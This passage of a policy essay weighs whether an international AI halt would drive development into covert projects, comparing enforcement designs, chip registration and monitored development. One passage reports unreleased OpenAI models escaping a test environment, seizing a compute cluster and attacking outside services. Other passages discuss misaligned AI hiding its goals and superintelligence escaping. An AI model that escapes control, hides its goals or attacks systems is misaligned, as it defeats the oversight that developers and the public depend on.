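| C. Open competition is fairly safe and secrecy doubles the danger | 90% × 5% | 4.5% | 10% × 10% | 1% |
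| D. As in A, but many projects evade the halt | 90% × 50% | 45% | 66% × 80% | 53% |

The AI Futures Project's upper estimate for the covert project in its scenario is 10 percent. If three independent projects each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent.

The halt does better in cases A and C and worse in B and D. In general, it reduces the risk if:

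chance of covert ASI ÷ chance of open ASI < danger of open ASI ÷ danger of covert ASI

If open competition has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, secrecy can at most double that risk, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, secrecy could make it up to 20 times higher. The objection that a halt drives AI development into secrecy is therefore most convincing to people who think open development is fairly safe.

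Opinions differ widely on how dangerous AI development is. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo said that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. He put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments carry out Plan A. IFP finds the risks of automated AI research plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

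Kokotajlo also argues that, to be consistent, anyone who fears small hidden projects should fear large legal ones more. If 100,000 chips in a basement could produce superintelligence in two years, companies with far more chips could probably do it in a few months. This makes case D harder to defend. If the faster race raised the danger of open competition from 50 to 80 percent, the risk without a halt would be 72 percent, and the halt would again be safer.

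The formulas leave out the benefits of AI that a halt would delay, such as new treatments for diseases. That loss would be smaller if people could keep using today's models, which Kokotajlo thinks would change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years. The formulas also leave out what happens after ten years. A halt that only postpones the same race gains little besides time, unless people use that time to make AI safer.

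### Whether secret work is less safe

A covert team would have no outside evaluators, and its few critics would be colleagues who had already agreed to break the rules. Outside scrutiny matters because a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers can't simply test for such failures, and that they might have to stop several times and repeat some training runs. Under Plan A, rival companies could examine each other's research and would have good reason to point out dangers.

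The Soviet biological weapons program shows how badly secret work can go wrong. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, apparently because workers at a military plant had failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But secret teams can also be careful. Before testing a bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't.

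It isn't obvious whether a covert team would hurry more than a legal company. Fear of discovery would push the covert team to hurry. If other governments had a 30 percent chance of finding the project each year, stopping for six months to fix a safety problem would add a 16 percent chance of discovery. But the covert team might have no rival close behind, while a legal company with a three-month lead would lose it by stopping for three months.

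Having fewer chips slows a hidden project, which gives its staff more time to understand each new system. It also leaves less compute for safety. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safety method that needs ten times as much compute. A company that kept buying chips could add that much in a year or two. If the project in the running example adopted the method, its research would grow from 12 years to about 70, using the earlier estimate that a tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold. Its leaders would be under strong pressure not to use the method.

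A hidden model would run in fewer copies and have no access to customers' computers, so ordinary accidents and misuse would do less harm. These limits would offer little protection against a superintelligence that escaped and copied itself elsewhere.

Leaders who fear losing control of AI might insist on caution even in a secret project, but those who fear it most are also the least likely to start one. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought that if the United States and China were frightened enough to adopt a strict halt, neither would want to cheat. If so, most governments that did cheat would be those that took the danger less seriously.

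*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government-led project report at regular intervals and whenever its compute passes set thresholds, give staff a formal way to dissent, and protect whistleblowers. It also recommends keeping the option to abandon rapid development if evidence suggests it can't be done safely. A covert project could adopt most of this internally, but it couldn't let whistleblowers go to outsiders.

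Even a well-run covert project could be dangerous, because success would give one government sole control of a superintelligence. Open competition could end the same way if a small lead grew into a large one, but rivals would at least have a chance to notice the lead growing.

A secret project is probably more dangerous than an open one that reaches the same capability, but nobody has measured by how much. Case B in the table requires secrecy to make AI 16 times as dangerous, and none of these arguments comes close to establishing that.

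### The secrecy that already exists

The comparison also depends on how open AI development is without a halt, and much of it is already secret. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models available only to American national security agencies that work with classified information. The next month, OpenAI said an unreleased model had achieved a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that the company would not release a model with that level of skill for several months.

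IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. These internal models can already cause harm. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but simpler incidents. A government that had promised not to develop AI would have a strong reason to hide such an incident.

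Outside evaluators see only part of this work. In 2026, the nonprofit METR reviewed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One of its staff wrote in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff examined the answers, and the companies could redact them before publication. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss everything. In one exercise, one employee tested a company's safeguards for three weeks without telling his manager how it was going.

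Once METR could discuss its findings more widely, people raised many points that the small group had missed. This is some of the best direct evidence that secrecy harms safety work, though it is one evaluator's account and doesn't show that those points changed METR's conclusions.

Commercial AI work is already partly secret, so an assessor should compare covert work with that, not with work under full public scrutiny. A halt would remove the limited access that evaluators have now and the chance for millions of users to find faults.

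### A total freeze and monitored development

Kokotajlo thinks a total freeze is more vulnerable to covert projects than Plan A, under which governments could adjust the speed of legal development to keep it ahead of any hidden project. He told 80,000 Hours that if legal developers made no progress, people should worry that a large covert project would eventually "build something crazy". He adds that legal projects shouldn't go too fast either, because the hidden team would probably steal much of its progress from them.

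To see how much legal progress this takes, suppose a covert project starts one year behind the legal frontier and advances at a sixth of an unrestricted company's speed.

| Speed of legal development | Time until the covert project catches up |
|---|---|
| none | 6 years |
| a tenth of full speed | 15 years |
| a sixth of full speed or more | never |

By the earlier estimate, the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario would be about 62 times slower than legal projects running at full speed, so legal development at 2 percent of full speed would stay ahead of it.

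Staying ahead of a cheating government helps if the main danger is that it uses its AI to dominate others, since the others would have better AI to defend themselves. It helps much less if nobody can control a superintelligence. In that case, how soon any project builds one matters more than who is ahead, and legal AI development could bring that date closer. MIRI wants a stricter halt because it considers the chance of losing control unacceptable even with international oversight.

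Monitored development also depends on governments recognizing dangerous research. What worries Kokotajlo most about Plan A is that regulators will approve something unsafe, and he thinks anyone who is very afraid of this should prefer a total shutdown. He prefers Plan A mainly because he doesn't expect a shutdown to last.

### Davidson's objection about accumulated chips

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that monitored development would make any later race much faster. Plan A would limit new methods from about 2030 but let companies keep adding chips, which Davidson compares to dry tinder piling up beside a fire. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and 100 times as much again by 2040.

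If each tenfold increase in compute made an intelligence explosion about five times faster, a collapse of the deal would have these effects:

after 100 times more compute: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, so a year becomes about two weeks

after 10,000 times more compute: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, so a year becomes about 14 hours

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take time no matter how many chips a project has. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, more compute can't produce that result on the first day. This is a good reason to doubt the 14-hour figure, but even a year's progress in a month would leave other governments little time to respond.

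The AI Futures Project proposes making the new data centers easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States might build its data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each country's rival could seize them with less risk of a wider war. The chips could also need codes sent regularly by the rival country to keep working.

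Davidson doubts that governments would detect a violation and destroy the violator's chips quickly enough, or that they would choose to. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks could here stop them from punishing a violator, because the violator would destroy their data centers in return. Governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the violator could soon rebuild.

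Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not follow through. He replies that they would hold back only if they thought the danger was fairly low, and that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. This reply is weak because destroying the chips would become more expensive as the economy came to depend on them, so governments might tolerate a danger in 2038 that would have made them act in 2031.

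Davidson would rather ban new chips and factories and let methods improve slowly. If the ban went badly, governments could later allow more chips, whereas few would agree to destroy valuable existing data centers. Davidson thinks the main drawback is that adding chips is probably a safer way to improve AI, because developers can then use very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read. Methods also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. To limit leaks, Davidson suggests better security, and methods that work only on a very large scale or on the legal projects' specialized hardware.

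Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan" and said he would be happy with it. He still leans towards adding chips, because nobody can uninvent a method, and he suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips would also make it easier to use safety methods that need a lot of compute.

The choice depends partly on whether the deal is more likely to collapse than a covert project is to succeed. Friedman cites a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment, which is about five times the AI Futures Project's upper estimate of the chance that the covert project it considers would succeed. Davidson's version looks better on those figures, unless a successful covert project would be far more dangerous than a renewed race.

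Adding collapse to the earlier comparison also makes the halt look worse. Suppose covert projects don't succeed first, the halt then has a 48 percent chance of collapsing, and the race that follows is as likely to produce ASI as it would have been without a halt. The extra risk is:

0.9 × 0.48 × 0.9 × danger of the later race

If the later race has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, it adds 19 percentage points to the risk in case A, for a total of 27 percent. If the accumulated chips raised that chance to 80 percent, the total would be 39 percent, still below the 45 percent without a halt. But an assessor who put the danger of open competition at 10 percent would estimate the risk without a halt at only 9 percent. If the accumulated chips then raised the danger of a later race to 50 percent, the collapse alone would add 19 points, making the halt much worse than no halt.

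One commenter on *AI 2040* proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The commenter estimated that if the halt then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

| Design | Legal AI | Covert project | If the halt collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze that keeps chips in legal use (MIRI draft) | stays at today's level | could eventually overtake it | the race resumes with all the chips then in existence |
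| Plan A | improves mainly through more chips | stays behind if legal progress is fast enough | the race is much faster unless governments destroy the new chips |
| Davidson's alternative | improves mainly through better methods | gains from leaked methods | the race resumes with better methods but few new chips |
| Dismantling the chip industry | stays at today's level | could overtake it, but can't replace broken chips | rebuilding delays the race by many years |

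Chips could also build up under the MIRI draft, since it allows factories to keep producing them under inspection. A freeze avoids this only if it limits the number of chips as well as their use.

### What published research gives a covert project

Plan A would require legal developers to publish their methods. Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make it almost trivial to check whether companies were following agreed safety practices. However, hidden teams could read the same papers. In the scenario quoted in *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works, which the scenario describes as "a huge gift" to any covert project.

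Published research helps a covert project catch up much more under a freeze than under Plan A. Under Plan A, a new method that makes every chip twice as useful helps legal and covert projects in the same proportion, so a legal project with 200 times as many chips keeps its 200-fold advantage. Under a freeze, legal developers are not allowed to use the method to build better models, so only the covert project benefits. A freeze therefore needs limits on research, which the MIRI draft includes.

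This protection fails for methods that Plan A's regulators ban. Companies would still have to publish these methods, but only cheats would use them. Davidson warns that a government that left the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them.

It could also fail if somebody discovered a method that needed very little compute. A commenter on *Plan A* noted that, by one estimate, a human brain performs about one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second, roughly as much as one H100. If the covert team in the running example learned to imitate the brain that efficiently, it could run the equivalent of 100,000 human minds. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses seem to have been rare. That is reassuring for a halt of a few years, but less so for one meant to last decades.

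### Giving owners a reason to register their chips

Owners are more likely to declare their chips if they can still use them legally. Renting for $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s would earn about $1.75 billion a year, which an owner would lose by hiding them. Rents would probably fall under a halt, as MIRI expects the legal market to be strong but weaker than today's. If inspectors switched off all registered chips, an owner who declared them would lose that income too.

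Inspection is harder if chips may still be used for legal work. MIRI notes that checking whether chips have power is technically simple, while devices that could identify forbidden work on running chips would take years to develop. If a halt began soon, some chips might therefore have to be kept off at first and their owners compensated.

An amnesty could bring in chips whose owners fear punishment for how they got them. Between 2009 and 2018, the US tax authority offered reduced penalties to people who declared hidden foreign accounts. More than 56,000 taxpayers used the program and paid $11.1 billion, partly because foreign banks had begun to hand over customers' names. A chip amnesty would likewise work best if owners expected inspectors to trace them through sales records. For chips smuggled into China, the United States would also have to promise not to use the declarations to prosecute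 the sellers.

An amnesty would leave fewer innocent sites to investigate, though it wouldn't persuade a government that was hiding chips on purpose to declare them. In the earlier example with one hidden site among 1,000 candidates, a flagged site had a 2 percent chance of being the hidden one. If 90 percent of the innocent owners registered, that chance would rise to 15 percent. The amnesty should cover only chips bought before governments announced it, and should end on a fixed date. Otherwise, owners could keep buying and hiding chips and declare them only when inspectors came close.

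### A supervised project to estimate what a hidden one could do

Under a total freeze, governments would gradually lose track of what a given number of chips could achieve. The supervised "shadow" project mentioned earlier, limited to the number of chips a covert team might have, could keep them informed.

MIRI is undecided about the idea and would leave the decision to the negotiators. It compares the project both to a legitimate security test, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, and to chasing a ghost off a cliff. MIRI argues that governments wouldn't need a halt if international supervision could make work towards superintelligence safe. But it also thinks it would be bad to have no idea what a covert project could do, especially if the halt lasted for decades.

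If the shadow project and the covert project started together with 100,000 chips each, they would reach a dangerous capability at about the same time, so the shadow project would be too late to give a warning. With a million chips, the shadow project might do 12 years' work in two, but governments would be running the kind of project the halt was meant to prevent. The shadow project's model weights would also be the most valuable thing a covert team could steal, since they would let the team skip the research.

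Smaller tests would avoid most of this danger. Supervised teams could measure how much they can improve a published model in six months with a few hundred chips, or how quickly they find better methods, and stop well before the models became dangerous. The results would help governments decide when to lower a compute threshold. They would be less useful for judging the risk of a sudden breakthrough, because a covert team might find a method the supervised teams had missed.

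If one country ran such tests alone, its rivals would have good reason to suspect a covert project. The parties would have to run them jointly, at a declared site, with inspectors from each side able to switch off the chips.
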